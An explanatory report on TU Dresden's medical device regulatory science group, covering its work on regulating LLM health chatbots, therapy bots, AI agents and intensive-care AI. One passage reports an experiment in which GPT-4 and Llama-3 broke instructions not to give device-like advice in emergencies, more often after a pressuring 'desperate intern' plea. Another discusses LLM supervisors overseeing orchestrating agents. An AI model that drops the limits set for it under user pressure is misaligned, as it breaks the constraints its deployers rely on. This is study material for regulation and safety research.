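# Stephen Gilbert's research group on medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden

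## What is the group, and how is regulatory science organized there?

The Medical Device Regulatory Science group is a small research team at TU Dresden, a university in eastern Germany. Stephen Gilbert, a computational biologist by training, has led it since 2022. Its members study the rules for medical devices: what evidence a maker should have to produce before a device reaches patients, who should check that evidence, and how to detect if the device later performs worse than promised. Researchers call this field regulatory science. It differs from regulatory affairs, in which company departments guide a particular product through the existing rules.

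Most of the group's work concerns software, above all AI. The group belongs to the Else Kröner Fresenius Center (EKFZ) for Digital Health, which says on its website that the reason for this focus is that many new devices rely on algorithms that can change within months, weeks or days. The center considers the present rules too rigid for such devices.

### How a device reaches the European market

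The word "device" covers more in law than in ordinary speech. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) summarizes the EU definition as any instrument, implant, material or software that its manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease or injury. This includes sticking plasters, artificial heart valves and AI assistants for the operating room. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use described in the maker's labels, instructions and marketing. According to *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026), a hospital program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is normally a device, but one that only helps a ward allocate its resources normally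 is not, even if it reads the same patient records.

For products that do count, the main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017; a parallel regulation covers laboratory tests. The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing potential harm. For most class I products, the maker examines its own evidence and declares that the product conforms. From class IIa upward, an outside organization called a notified body has to examine the evidence first. Decision support for intensive care usually falls into class IIa or higher, so the maker of the sepsis program would need a notified body.

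EU member states designate the notified bodies, and manufacturers pay them fees. *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe* (Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) counts about 53 of them, in a market with more than 37,000 medical technology companies. For certain high-risk devices, an expert panel also gives the notified body an opinion but has no vote on the outcome. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer may put the CE marking on the product and sell it throughout the EU. More than 100 jurisdictions accept the marking.

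No government authority approves the device at any point in this sequence. National authorities inspect the notified bodies and supervise products once they are on the market. The maker must keep collecting data on how the device performs. If it wants to make a change that affects the device's safety or intended purpose, the notified body must review the device again.

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, adds its own requirements. According to Freyer and colleagues, decision-support software for intensive care would usually count as high-risk under the Act. In the United States, a single federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), both sets the requirements and authorizes devices.

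The MDR bars notified bodies from consulting, so a developer who is unsure what evidence will be enough cannot hire one to explain. Only 11% of national authorities offer scientific advice that goes beyond clinical trials, according to a figure cited by Schönfelder and colleagues. This lack of advice in Europe helps to explain why a university might want its own specialists.

### A chair in a medical faculty

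The center has existed at the university and its hospital since September 2019. The Else Kröner Fresenius Foundation, a German non-profit that supports medical research, funds it with about 40 million euros over ten years. According to the foundation's *EKFZ for Digital Health*, outside experts reviewed the center on site after four years, and the foundation then approved 20 million euros for the second five years. The center's projects usually pair an experienced clinician with a technical specialist, and 32 such projects had received support by the time of the review. Much of what these pairs build could become a medical device, so the center opened a Regulatory Affairs Office before it had a professor of regulatory science. The office's staff help the teams turn ideas into marketable products.

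The professorship followed in 2022. In TU Dresden's *Bringing innovations to patients faster* (2022), the dean of medicine, Esther Troost, said that Germany had only a few academic structures in this field and that none of the existing professorships belonged to a medical faculty. Dresden's was the first that did. In the Else Kröner Fresenius Foundation's *Getting medical devices into patient care faster*, its chairman, Michael Madeja, explained that the foundation wanted research findings to carry more weight in device regulation, to benefit both patient safety and innovation. Gilbert began in March 2022 according to the university's announcement and the center's annual report, the EKFZ for Digital Health's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023), but in February according to TU Dresden's *Stephen Gilbert becomes a second member of the faculty* (2026). The center now has three other professorships,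 in clinical AI, electronic tissue technologies and medical nanotechnology.

The group's research has a practical focus because of Gilbert's earlier jobs. After a doctorate at the University of Leeds and a period of research in cell physiology, he worked from 2017 to 2019 at Biotronik, which makes cardiac implants, and from May 2019 at Ada Health, a Berlin company whose app uses AI to assess users' symptoms. At both companies he was responsible for clinical evaluation, the part of an approval file that uses clinical data to show that a device is safe and works as intended. He had therefore prepared this evidence for both hardware and AI software before he began to study whether the requirements make sense.

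Soon after he arrived, Gilbert told TU Dresden's journal that European universities often lag behind American ones in turning scientific and technical advances into marketable products, partly because EU regulation is stricter (*Innovative Medizinprodukte schneller zum Patienten bringen*, 2022). He gave no figures for the gap and did not estimate how much of it regulation explains, but he argued that research on regulation could shorten the time from idea to use. As part of his chair, he therefore also advises innovators in TU Dresden's network, especially on the clinical requirements, and he wants them to settle their strategy for clinical evidence early in development. Through this work, the group also learns of developers' difficulties early and at first hand. The interview mentions no similar arrangement for patients' organizations.

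Gilbert said the approval system presupposes a fixed product, so any change affecting clinical performance requires a notice to the authority and a fresh review. This poorly suits AI software that its maker retrains on new data after launch, which Gilbert regards as more advanced and more useful to patients. He praised an FDA proposal under which a maker would specify in advance how far a device's performance may change, then monitor the device while it learns from real use. The FDA has since put such plans into practice, but Freyer and colleagues point out that the MDR still has no explicit counterpart. Gilbert said Europe would still need its own guidance, and developers would need methods for showing from real-world data that a device stays safe while it is being retrained.

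By October 2026, the emphasis of Gilbert's criticism had shifted. In his article with Schönfelder and colleagues, he attributes Europe's problems less to strict requirements than to the number of bodies that share responsibility for them. This is a question of economics and administration as much as of medicine. The group is still based mainly in the medical faculty, but Gilbert has also been a member of the university's Faculty of Business and Economics since January 2026. When TU Dresden welcomed him to that faculty, it described his research as interdisciplinary, with links to medicine, economics, policy and informatics.

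Students mostly encounter regulatory science within other programs. In the winter of 2022/23, the medical faculty and the faculty of electrical engineering started a joint degree in biomedical engineering. The center's professorships and junior groups contribute courses, internships and thesis topics, but the EKFZ for Digital Health describes their contribution collectively, so Gilbert's own share is unclear. The center also runs a spring school, where students of medicine, computer science, mathematics, economics and engineering take courses together, and a guest lecture series that focuses on clinical AI and regulatory science, according to the center's *News & Events*.

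### Who works in the group

The group's page on the EKFZ for Digital Health website has an undated photograph of a team of six, two men and four women, without names. Some of their names appear in press releases and publication lists.

Oscar Freyer is a research associate in Gilbert's team, according to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025). Freyer has been first author of the group's papers on health applications of large language models (AI models that produce text in reply to a prompt), on AI agents (which carry out several steps of a task by themselves), and on AI devices for intensive care. Anett Schönfelder is a researcher in the team, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health's *Europe needs stronger regulatory science for medical AI and MedTech*. Schönfelder works on how Europe organizes its regulation and was first author of a proposal for European centers of regulatory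 science.

Rebecca Mathias and Max Ostermann are first authors of papers that the EKFZ for Digital Health lists under Gilbert's professorship. Mathias has written on human factors (the ways people misread, misuse or over-trust a device) and on building channels for user feedback into AI products. Ostermann has written on chatbots that behave like therapists. Stephan Buch co-authored two papers on intensive care, Sanddhya Jayabalan co-authored the paper on agents, and Bouchra Derraz was first author of a 2024 paper on personalized cancer treatment that the center announced. Neither co-authorship nor the center's announcements show whether they were employed in the group.

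It is unclear which of the authors named above, if any, are writing a dissertation with Gilbert. The group's page invites people to join at any level but lists no doctoral candidates or thesis topics. The center's 2022 annual report has a page on one young researcher's path to a doctorate, but that researcher is an ultrasound engineer from another project.

The members' disciplines are only partly documented. Gilbert brings computational biology and experience in clinical evaluation. The university and the center list a position and a topic for Freyer and Schönfelder, but no degree. The other fields the papers draw on are easier to see in the group's partners.

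### Partners in medicine and law

The group's closest partner is Jakob Nikolas Kather, an oncologist at the university hospital who became the center's professor of clinical AI in June 2022, three months after Gilbert started. Their groups moved into the same two floors. Kather's group trains neural networks to recognize patterns in images of tumors. It has lately begun to build AI agents as well, and in June 2025 it published one for treatment decisions in oncology. In July 2025 Kather, Freyer, Jayabalan and Gilbert published an article in *Nature Medicine* on how regulators should handle such agents. Kather also co-wrote papers with Gilbert's group on language-model health applications, therapy chatbots and cancer treatment.

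The partnership with Kather, who builds the newest systems and treats patients, gives the regulatory researchers a close view of what those systems can do. Kather also co-wrote the proposals on agents, and because he develops agents himself, he would gain, at least scientifically, from a workable path to approval. In TU Dresden's announcement of the article, he spoke about the opportunities for medicine and the open questions of safety and accountability, while Freyer and Gilbert made the case for regulatory reform.

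The group turns to hospital departments for other medical knowledge. The intensive-care paper by Freyer and colleagues lists affiliations in intensive care medicine and medical informatics at the Charité hospital in Berlin, and in surgery in Dresden and at Yale. Co-author Hannah Muti is a physician in Kather's group.

Daniel Truhn, a senior physician at the university hospital in Aachen who works on machine learning, is more closely associated with Kather than with Gilbert. Truhn spoke at the center's annual conference in 2022. In May 2025, he and Kather were among four recipients of a research prize, according to *Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health* on TU Dresden's research portal. Neither the talk nor the prize is evidence of research with Gilbert, and no joint paper by Truhn and Gilbert has been found.

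The group's legal expertise comes largely from outside Dresden. Timo Minssen, who works in a center for the law of bioscience innovation at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, has written with the group on the reform of European device regulation and on the proposed research centers. Tom Melvin, a regulatory scholar at the University of Galway's Institute for Clinical Trials, sits on the European Medicines Agency's expert panels for medical devices. Erik Vollebregt, a Dutch lawyer who specializes in medical devices, co-wrote an early argument with Gilbert and Melvin in 2023 that medical chatbots need approval as devices. Another partner, Christian Johner, heads the Johner Institute, a German firm that advises device makers.

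How much the outside experts shape the result varies. In the October 2026 article, Schönfelder and colleagues state that Schönfelder and Gilbert developed the idea and wrote the first draft, and that Melvin and Minssen then contributed to the writing, interpretation and revision. The argument as a whole therefore started in Dresden, though it is unclear how much of the article's long passage on what the EU treaties allow an agency to do came from the lawyer.

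### Gilbert's declared interests

The October 2026 article includes a long list of Gilbert's competing interests, the financial and professional ties that might influence his judgment. He has or has had consulting relationships with digital health companies including Ada Health, Flo, Una Health, Thymia and Lindus Health, as well as the consumer health company Haleon and High-Tech Gründerfonds, a German investor in start-ups. The list also includes consulting for two public bodies, the European Commission's department for research and, with funding from the United Nations Development Programme, the Saudi Food and Drug Authority. The declaration does not separate current clients from former ones or give any sums. Gilbert also holds share options in Ada Health, which are rights to buy its shares on set terms and normally become more valuable when the company does. He is an editor for the News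 and Views section of *npj Digital Medicine*, where the group often publishes.

The options matter most, because the group writes about rules that apply to products like Ada's. An established maker of health software can profit both from faster approval, which would lower its costs, and from firm action against unapproved chatbots, which would remove some of its competitors. The group has argued for both. That does not make either argument wrong, and many people who understand device approval well enough to study it learned it in industry. But because of the options, a recommendation that rests mainly on the group's judgment of what would work deserves more caution than a test of an app that anyone can repeat.

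His work for the Commission raises a different problem, which is independent confirmation. Schönfelder and colleagues support their criticism of the European system partly with a Commission study in which every company interviewed described an "accountability vacuum". The article's text attributes the study to the Commission's research department, while its reference list gives Gilbert as first author. He also sits on the advisory group of another study of device regulation, which the consultancy Ernst & Young coordinates for the Commission's health department, which manages device policy. Melvin is in a comparable position because he chairs the regulatory committee of the Biomedical Alliance in Europe, an association of medical societies whose call for reform is among those the article compares. All of these roles appear in the article's declarations or references, and they show how few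 people in Europe write the studies, advise on the policy and assess the proposals.

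## What has the group argued about language models and AI agents in medicine?

By the end of 2022, chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) could hold a fluent conversation, and people soon began asking them what might be causing a new symptom or turning to them for mental health support. In June 2023, Gilbert, Melvin, Vollebregt and two other specialists, Hugh Harvey and Paul Wicks, responded with an article in *Nature Medicine*. They argued that an LLM used in medical decision-making is a medical device and that the authorities must regulate it as one. They restated this thesis that October in the Digital Medicine Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023). The group has kept to this position since, but has also argued with growing insistence that device law suits these products badly.

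### Chatbots that give medical advice

*Dangerous chatbots* (2023) argues that an LLM has no model of medical truth to check its text against, so it can produce a convincing answer that is wrong, and the user cannot judge the evidence behind it. Users may also trust a conversational answer more than a page of search results. The paper concludes that almost every medical use of an LLM needs regulatory control in both the EU and the United States. US law exempts some software that advises professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. The group argued that LLMs did not qualify for this exemption because nobody could explain their outputs.

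Models have improved a good deal since then, but the legal claim depends on a chatbot's intended purpose, not its error rate. A more accurate chatbot would be easier to get approved but would still need approval.

The 2023 article also described limited cases in which an LLM could be approved under existing rules. Freyer and colleagues later listed the article's conditions for approval. The maker must define the product's purpose and limits, and technical guardrails must keep the output within them. The underlying model's provider must permit medical use, which at the time ruled out most commercial models. Tests must match the purpose and may include clinical trials, and a health professional must make the final decision. These conditions fit a tool that clinicians use for a defined task and leave little room for an open-ended adviser to patients.

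In February 2025 Gilbert told the German engineering magazine VDE dialog (2025) that he knew of no approved LLM-based device. By that May, according to the group's intensive-care paper, there was one in the EU and one in the UK, but none in the United States. TU Dresden says the recent approvals were for narrowly defined tasks, which is roughly what one would expect from the 2023 conditions.

### Three choices for generalist models

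In April 2024, Gilbert and Kather discussed a harder case in *Nature Reviews Cancer*: "generalist" medical models, which handle many kinds of data and many tasks. Such a model could interpret the endoscopy video, pathology slides and health record of a patient with colorectal cancer. But approval covers a defined purpose, set of clinical indications and target population, and a model that can answer questions it wasn't trained for isn't limited in these ways.

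TU Dresden's *Cancer treatment* (2024) presents three options that its two authors saw: change the law radically, block generalist models, or limit them to narrow uses. Regulators could take the third option today by approving a model as a device and restricting the prompts that clinicians may enter. Gilbert called this a possible solution but disliked it because it discards the ability that makes such a model worth having. Both authors thought blocking would be futile, since patients and doctors will use generic models anyway. They preferred a flexible approach in which physicians still interpret the models' output, though the announcement gives little detail about the new rules.

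Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), who had no part in the Dresden work, describe a similar problem in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. They imagine a tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for cancer on an X-ray. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, which is a use the maker never assessed. Risk management under the MDR starts from the intended use and works forward to the hazards. The three researchers propose that makers instead start from the likely users, tasks and hazards and work back to a purpose. This is a smaller change than Gilbert and Kather had in mind, because the maker would still have to state a purpose.

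### Enforcement, and an app that disclaims medical use

While that debate went on, developers were already selling LLM health apps. In August 2024, Freyer, Wiest, Kather and Gilbert argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that an app giving laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under both EU and US law, and that some such apps were plainly on the market without approval. In the EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of large language models in medicine* (2024), Gilbert called for both suitable methods for evaluating the technology and enforcement of current law in the clear cases. The four authors thought further hesitation would endanger users and damage the prospects of better products.

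For a follow-up paper from January 2025, Freyer and colleagues searched three app stores and the web and listed 16 products, none with device approval in the EU or the United States. They call the list a selection, and it includes a clinical note-taking program that may not need approval. The list is therefore evidence that a market exists, but it can't be used to estimate how much of that market breaks the law.

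Their main example is Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a free blood pressure app from a Hong Kong company that had an estimated five million downloads by June 2024. Users who open the app for the first time see a notice that it does not replace professional medical advice. The app includes a chatbot named "AI Doctor", which runs on GPT-4. Users can choose among five cartoon doctors, each labeled an expert in a different field. Each message uses two credits.

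Two reviewers tried three invented cases, and two physicians judged the answers. When the user reported chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the "cardiologist" chatbot mentioned angina and recommended an appointment, but the physicians said the user needed immediate care. When the user reported breathlessness and chest pain after a long flight, the chatbot diagnosed jet lag and advised rest, fluids and light exercise. It never mentioned pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. In the third case, a user with an inherited cancer gene wrote that they could not go on. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and suggested a professional, but missed the mental health crisis.

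Freyer and colleagues concluded that the app qualifies as a medical device because it has a claimed medical purpose. Its opening notice suggests that it is not a device, but the maker also chose the name "AI Doctor", the specialist titles and the treatment plans, which indicate that it is. Three conversations with a deliberately extreme example cannot yield an error rate, but none is needed to decide whether the app is a device. The group knew of no enforcement against any unapproved LLM health app in either jurisdiction. They wanted regulators to use their existing powers and app stores to meet their own legal duties.

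In the same article, the group looks for a "middle ground" between people who find the rules too slow and people who want no LLMs in medical decisions. Its suggestions include blinded prospective trials, answers that cite clinical guidelines, training against over-reliance, and running models inside the hospital so that patient data stays there. The group expects good benchmarks to be easier to build for narrow tools than for broad ones, which would need more human oversight.

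### Therapy chatbots

A simple prompt can make a general-purpose chatbot act as a therapist, even if no company has sold it as one. Ostermann, Freyer, Verhees, Kather and Gilbert addressed this in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Their title adapts the duck test, so that a therapy bot that behaves like a duck is "a medically regulated duck". According to the EKFZ for Digital Health's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025), they showed that some chatbots give therapy-like guidance, or even impersonate licensed clinicians, without approval. They concluded that LLMs with therapy-like functions should count as medical devices. This argument relies much more on what the software does than the group's argument about the blood pressure app, which relied mostly on the maker's own labels.

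The group recommends that LLMs tell users they are not approved mental health tools, never pose as therapists, keep to basic non-medical information, and direct people to professional help when they need it. Anyone should be able to check that LLMs meet these requirements with freely available tests. Unlike the blood pressure app's disclaimer, the notice to users comes with limits on what the chatbot does.

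A companion article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, by the Maastricht lawyer Mindy Nunez Duffourc, the Dresden psychiatrist Falk Gerrik Verhees and Gilbert, discusses AI characters, humanlike personas to which users can become strongly attached. Duffourc points out that the law often does not class them as products, so they escape safety checks. The EU AI Act requires providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the three writers consider this too little for vulnerable people. They propose age verification, risk assessment before launch, and a separate "Guardian Angel" AI that would watch for dangerous patterns in a conversation and intervene. The announcement reports no trial of such a system, which would have to monitor very private conversations.

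Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), from an American research institute, applies almost the same test: whether a chatbot looks and acts like therapy. The institute's research found that people regularly use LLMs as mental health tools, regardless of how developers label them.

### AI agents and one fixed purpose

In July 2025 Freyer, Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert published *Overcoming Regulatory Barriers to the Implementation of AI Agents in Healthcare* in *Nature Medicine*. The agents they discuss consist of an LLM connected to databases and to tools for tasks such as image analysis, note-taking and managing patient data. The LLM selects the next step, handles errors and detects when the task is complete.

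Device law assumes a narrow task and human oversight as well as a fixed product. The intended purpose links these assumptions because it determines which hazards the maker must study, which patients to test the device on and what counts as good performance. If a hospital asks an agent to prepare a cancer patient's case for a treatment meeting, the agent might read a scan, look up a guideline and draft a recommendation, then take different steps for the next patient. The maker cannot list every possible sequence of steps in advance, and a new tool or database can change the result even if the LLM stays the same.

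TU Dresden sorts the proposed remedies by how soon they could apply. Regulators could immediately extend enforcement discretion, under which they acknowledge that a product is a device but choose not to enforce certain requirements. In the later intensive-care paper, Freyer and colleagues limit this option to low-risk products and add that regulators would have to watch the market closely to make sure the risk is low. Regulators could also immediately classify some systems as non-devices even though they serve a medical purpose.

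For the medium term, the authors propose voluntary alternative pathways and adaptive pathways. In the first, a maker can choose a review designed for its kind of product instead of the standard one. Adaptive pathways rely less on a single decision before sale and more on continuing supervision, with data from real use and repeated updates. Regulators could move a product back to the standard route in cases of misconduct. The authors consider these two pathways the most effective and realistic of their proposals.

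For the long term, the group suggests regulating agents somewhat as medicine qualifies its professionals. An agent would go through structured training and gain autonomy only after performing safely and effectively. Six months earlier, Freyer and colleagues had called a similar proposal by other researchers "highly speculative", so the group seems to have become more open to the idea. It gives a smaller role to regulatory sandboxes, where developers test products under relaxed rules with a regulator's help, because they take up too much of the authorities' time to support widespread use.

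The authors expect that, without substantial reform, meaningful use of autonomous agents in healthcare will probably remain impossible in the medium term. In a university announcement (TU Dresden, 2025), Gilbert called for "bold and forward-thinking reforms" and urged regulators to start preparing now. The ranking of the remedies is the authors' judgment. Some regulators have begun to pilot alternative pathways, but the announcement cites no results from these pilots.

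### Five stages in intensive care

In their March 2026 paper, Freyer and colleagues apply the argument about agents more concretely, to intensive care. They sort AI systems into five "paradigms" by scope (the range of tasks) and scale (from one patient to a whole unit with its equipment).

| Paradigm | Example | Role of clinicians | Fit with device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow AI, single patient | Warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall | Review each alert | Good; the route to market is clear |
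| 2. Narrow AI, multiple patients | Ranks all patients by their risk of getting worse in the next six hours | Decide whom to see first | Good, but one patient's ranking affects the others |
| 3. Broad AI, single patient | Combines vital signs, laboratory results and notes to suggest diagnoses and next steps | Confirm or supervise | Possible, but the rules need updating |
| 4. Broad AI, multiple patients | Summarizes the whole unit, flags problems and proposes task lists | Confirm or supervise | Possible, with the difficulties of both 2 and 3 |
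| 5. Orchestrating AI | Collects bedside data, starts other programs, alerts staff, triggers imaging and records what happened | Supervise from a distance, or take no part in some decisions | Poor; no risk class applies |

Most approved devices belong to the first paradigm. The paper found no approved intensive-care products in the last three paradigms and no studies of AI agents in intensive care, so the fifth paradigm is a forecast.

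An orchestrating system does not fit device law well because the law judges one product at a time, while the system's behavior depends on its parts and how they are connected. An update to a sepsis program could change what the whole unit does, even if the program remains safe when used alone. The MDR's article on packs of several devices assumes a fixed combination. The AI Act would probably cover much of such a system, though it was not written for medicine. Liability also becomes harder to trace, since a hospital that significantly modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider.

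The group proposes keeping separate approvals for the medical components, requiring the parts to work together safely, and assessing how each update affects the whole system. They also suggest "agentic oversight", in which an independent LLM system supervises the orchestrator, with audit trails and a human override in case the supervisor fails. A supervisor built on similar technology may well miss the same errors as the orchestrator, so regulators would need a strict definition of "independent". The proposed rollout follows a more conventional sequence of benchmarks, simulation and then supervised use, with autonomy increasing in steps. It resembles the professional-training idea in a form that a hospital could start on now.

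### Whose intention counts?

Makers of general-purpose models can answer much of this by saying that they intend no medical use, and that intended use determines whether software is a medical device. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* supports them on EU law, under which a general tool does not become a medical device just because it suits medical use or because someone else uses it that way. This holds for ChatGPT even though it can answer medical questions. According to *Emerging shadow health systems*, the EU Court of Justice has confirmed that the manufacturer must specifically intend a medical purpose, which lets companies avoid the MDR through disclaimers and product descriptions. The UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, took a similar position in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It considered general LLMs without medical claims unlikely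 to qualify as medical devices, but LLMs that a developer adapts or directs toward medical purposes likely to qualify.

The group replies that a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about intention. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* states that in both the US and the EU, labeling, claims and functionality determine whether software is a medical device, and that a vendor's terms do not override them. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient is typically a device.

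This reply is convincing for "AI Doctor", whose marketing contradicted its own disclaimer. It is weaker for a general assistant with no medical marketing, where function is the only evidence of medical intention. If the Court requires a specific medical intention, function alone may not be enough in the EU. The group's thesis is therefore stronger for products aimed at health than for general chatbots. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* describes the practical result: consumers use general assistants for diagnosis and treatment, and bear almost all the risk of errors themselves.

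In an early experiment, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether instructions could stop language models from acting as medical devices. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, they told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were not authorized devices and must not give specific diagnoses or directives, especially in emergencies. They ran scenarios from five specialties five times on each model. On preventive care, every final answer complied. In emergencies such as cardiac arrest or sepsis, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's amounted to device-like advice. After a plea from a "desperate intern", the rates were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama-3.

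Both models are now old, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the result doesn't show what the models' makers intended. It counts against the narrow track that Gilbert and Kather described, at least where written instructions are the only barrier. But all the advice was clinically appropriate. A bystander at an opioid overdose is better off with a chatbot that breaks the rule and recommends naloxone, the antidote, than with one that obeys it. Weissman and colleagues therefore asked for criteria that take bystanders into account.

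### Strict now, flexible later

The group wants authorities to act against unapproved products now and to create easier routes to approval for similar products later. These demands don't conflict for an app like "AI Doctor", which Freyer and colleagues say should not be on sale even if there were a legal pathway for LLM apps. They also argue that the two demands depend on each other, because enforcement needs public and political confidence in the law, which unbalanced rules would not earn. But this makes it harder to enforce the law now and reform it later. Waiting for reform would leave unsafe apps on sale, while enforcing first may leave careful developers without a workable route to approval.

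The group complains that authorities do not enforce the law against LLM health apps, yet it also suggests enforcement discretion, in which authorities would openly decline to enforce some of that law. This would differ from current practice only if regulators announced which products it covered and kept checking them. Much would depend on which products they classed as low risk.

The FDA has already moved in this direction. In January 2026 it revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on the exemption Congress created in 2016. It will now use enforcement discretion for software that gives professionals a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". According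 to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee had complained that the 2022 version added conditions arguably not in the statute.

Professionals must still be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so the explainability objection from 2023 still applies. The change does not help chatbots for patients, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA also relaxed its policy on general wellness products, including some that measure blood glucose, which may benefit consumer products, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

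OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the same month. People can upload their health records, and it uses them to explain test results and help prepare for appointments. OpenAI says it is not a diagnostic tool. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law center at Harvard, argued in May that such a statement alone cannot keep the product outside FDA regulation. OpenAI initially did not offer it to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *Emerging shadow health systems* takes this as a sign that providers expect regulatory friction there.

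ChatGPT Health is a harder case for the group than "AI Doctor", because it is plainly aimed at health but does not openly claim to diagnose. The group does not appear to have published a statement on it in 2026. Its closest comment is in the intensive-care paper, where Freyer and colleagues say that Glass Health, an assistant for clinicians, would be a device in the EU but lacks the necessary approval. Under the test in the 2024 *Lancet Digital Health* article, whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device would depend on whether it gives laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. In October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

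## What has the group measured, and what guidance has it written?

In April 2026, Freyer, Buch and colleagues reported in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* that 36 AI-enabled devices for intensive care were on the EU and US markets. A 2025 review by Berkhout and colleagues had found that most AI models for intensive care were still in early development or initial validation, and that none were in full clinical use, although other researchers were already running studies on commercial products. Others can repeat and check the count of 36 devices, but most of the group's practical guidance is based on literature and expert agreement.

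### AI devices in intensive care

The American half of the search was fairly simple because the FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, and public summaries state what each one is for. Freyer and colleagues downloaded the summaries in July 2025, ran a text search for terms such as "sepsis" and "ventilation", and checked the results by hand.

Europe has no comparable list. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, has incomplete records and lacks statements of intended use. For products sold only in Europe, those statements are not public, so outsiders cannot look up the purpose that a CE marking covers. EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI in Intensive Care* names this lack of transparency as one of the two main gaps the group found in its intensive-care work.

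The researchers therefore combined several searches. They looked up every US device and its manufacturer in EUDAMED, found 29 studies in a search of the medical literature, and went through 166 web results for AI products with European approval. They then traced each candidate through registries, certificates and company websites. They had to take one ultrasound system's European risk class from a Slovak government database. The descriptions of what the EU-only products do come from the makers' websites.

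| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on the market | 15 | 27 |
| On this market only | 9 | 21 |
| First authorization | 2010 | 2008 |
| Authorizations resumed | 2021 | 2018 |
| Risk classes | One in class I, ten in IIa, two in IIb, two not identifiable | All in class II |

Six devices are on both markets. Thirteen of the 36 make predictions. One forecasts low blood pressure, and another estimates the risk that a patient will die or need readmission within seven days of leaving intensive care. Other products check the position of a breathing tube on a chest X-ray, or use AI to sharpen images from a portable MRI scanner. Two European products mainly serve as platforms for other programs, and the researchers had to add a category for them, "orchestration".

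This mix is unusual for medical AI. Freyer and colleagues compared it with an earlier classification of 1,016 FDA authorizations, in which 84.4% of devices relied on images and only 1.5% made predictions. In intensive care, 25% relied on images and 36.1% made predictions. The difference makes sense because intensive care patients can deteriorate quickly and their monitors constantly produce measurements.

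The survey provides weaker evidence on whether Europe lags behind. The authors attribute the gap between Europe's 15 devices and the United States' 27 mainly to Europe's later start, because both regions have authorized devices steadily since 2021. But European devices were also harder to find, so part of the gap may be products the search missed. The regions also draw the legal boundary differently, and many decision-support programs and purely administrative tools do not count as devices in the United States. Even within Europe, the maker of the aiOS platform sought certification, while the maker of the deepcOS platform did not.

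The authors also conclude that risk classes are more widely spread in Europe because different products are sold there, not because the same risk is judged differently. They base this on the six devices sold in both regions. All six are in class II in the United States, and the five whose EU class the authors could identify are in class IIa.

The total of 36 depends on how one counts. The list treats two versions of the CLEWICU warning system as separate devices, and does the same for the Swoop MRI scanner. It also includes a general-purpose ultrasound machine and a program intended to monitor patients on ordinary wards. But the search excluded software that hospitals built for themselves and broad products that do not mention intensive care. Freyer classified the devices and the other authors reviewed the result. The data still show that a number of such products exist, but they only support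 an approximate count of three dozen as of July 2025.

The survey did not grade the clinical evidence for each device. A maker generally does not need a peer-reviewed study to get a device authorized. In the United States, 24 of the 27 devices came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The new products usually differed from the older ones in small ways, such as a new risk score or a narrower patient group, but in three cases the older product was for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. At least one European product, the sepsis predictor NAVOY, has gone through a randomized validation study.

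Freyer and colleagues say their count challenges the view that little intensive-care AI has moved beyond research. It does so only in part, because they counted products a hospital could buy, and a product can be on sale without being in routine use anywhere. Berkhout's team had examined how far models had got in clinical practice. Freyer and colleagues also warn against treating authorization as proof of benefit and call for trials that measure patient outcomes.

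### Why a correct warning may not be enough

A prediction changes a patient's care only if someone acts on it, and intensive-care staff already hear too many alarms. Freyer and colleagues warn that AI monitors could add more, and they want evaluations to cover workload and usability as well as predictive accuracy.

Device makers already have to study how people use their products. But Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, point out that the relevant usability standard concentrates on laboratory settings, and that most such rules predate medical AI. In March 2026, Mathias and colleagues published a guide in *NEJM AI* to fill this gap. According to TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), it covers seven risks:

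- Users misread an output, partly because they cannot see how the system reached it.
- Users trust the system too much or too little.
- Users adopt a recommendation without judging it for themselves (automation bias).
- Clinicians lose skills that they no longer practice (deskilling).
- The technology puts its users under strain (technostress).
- Use spreads beyond the purpose for which the maker tested the device (indication creep).
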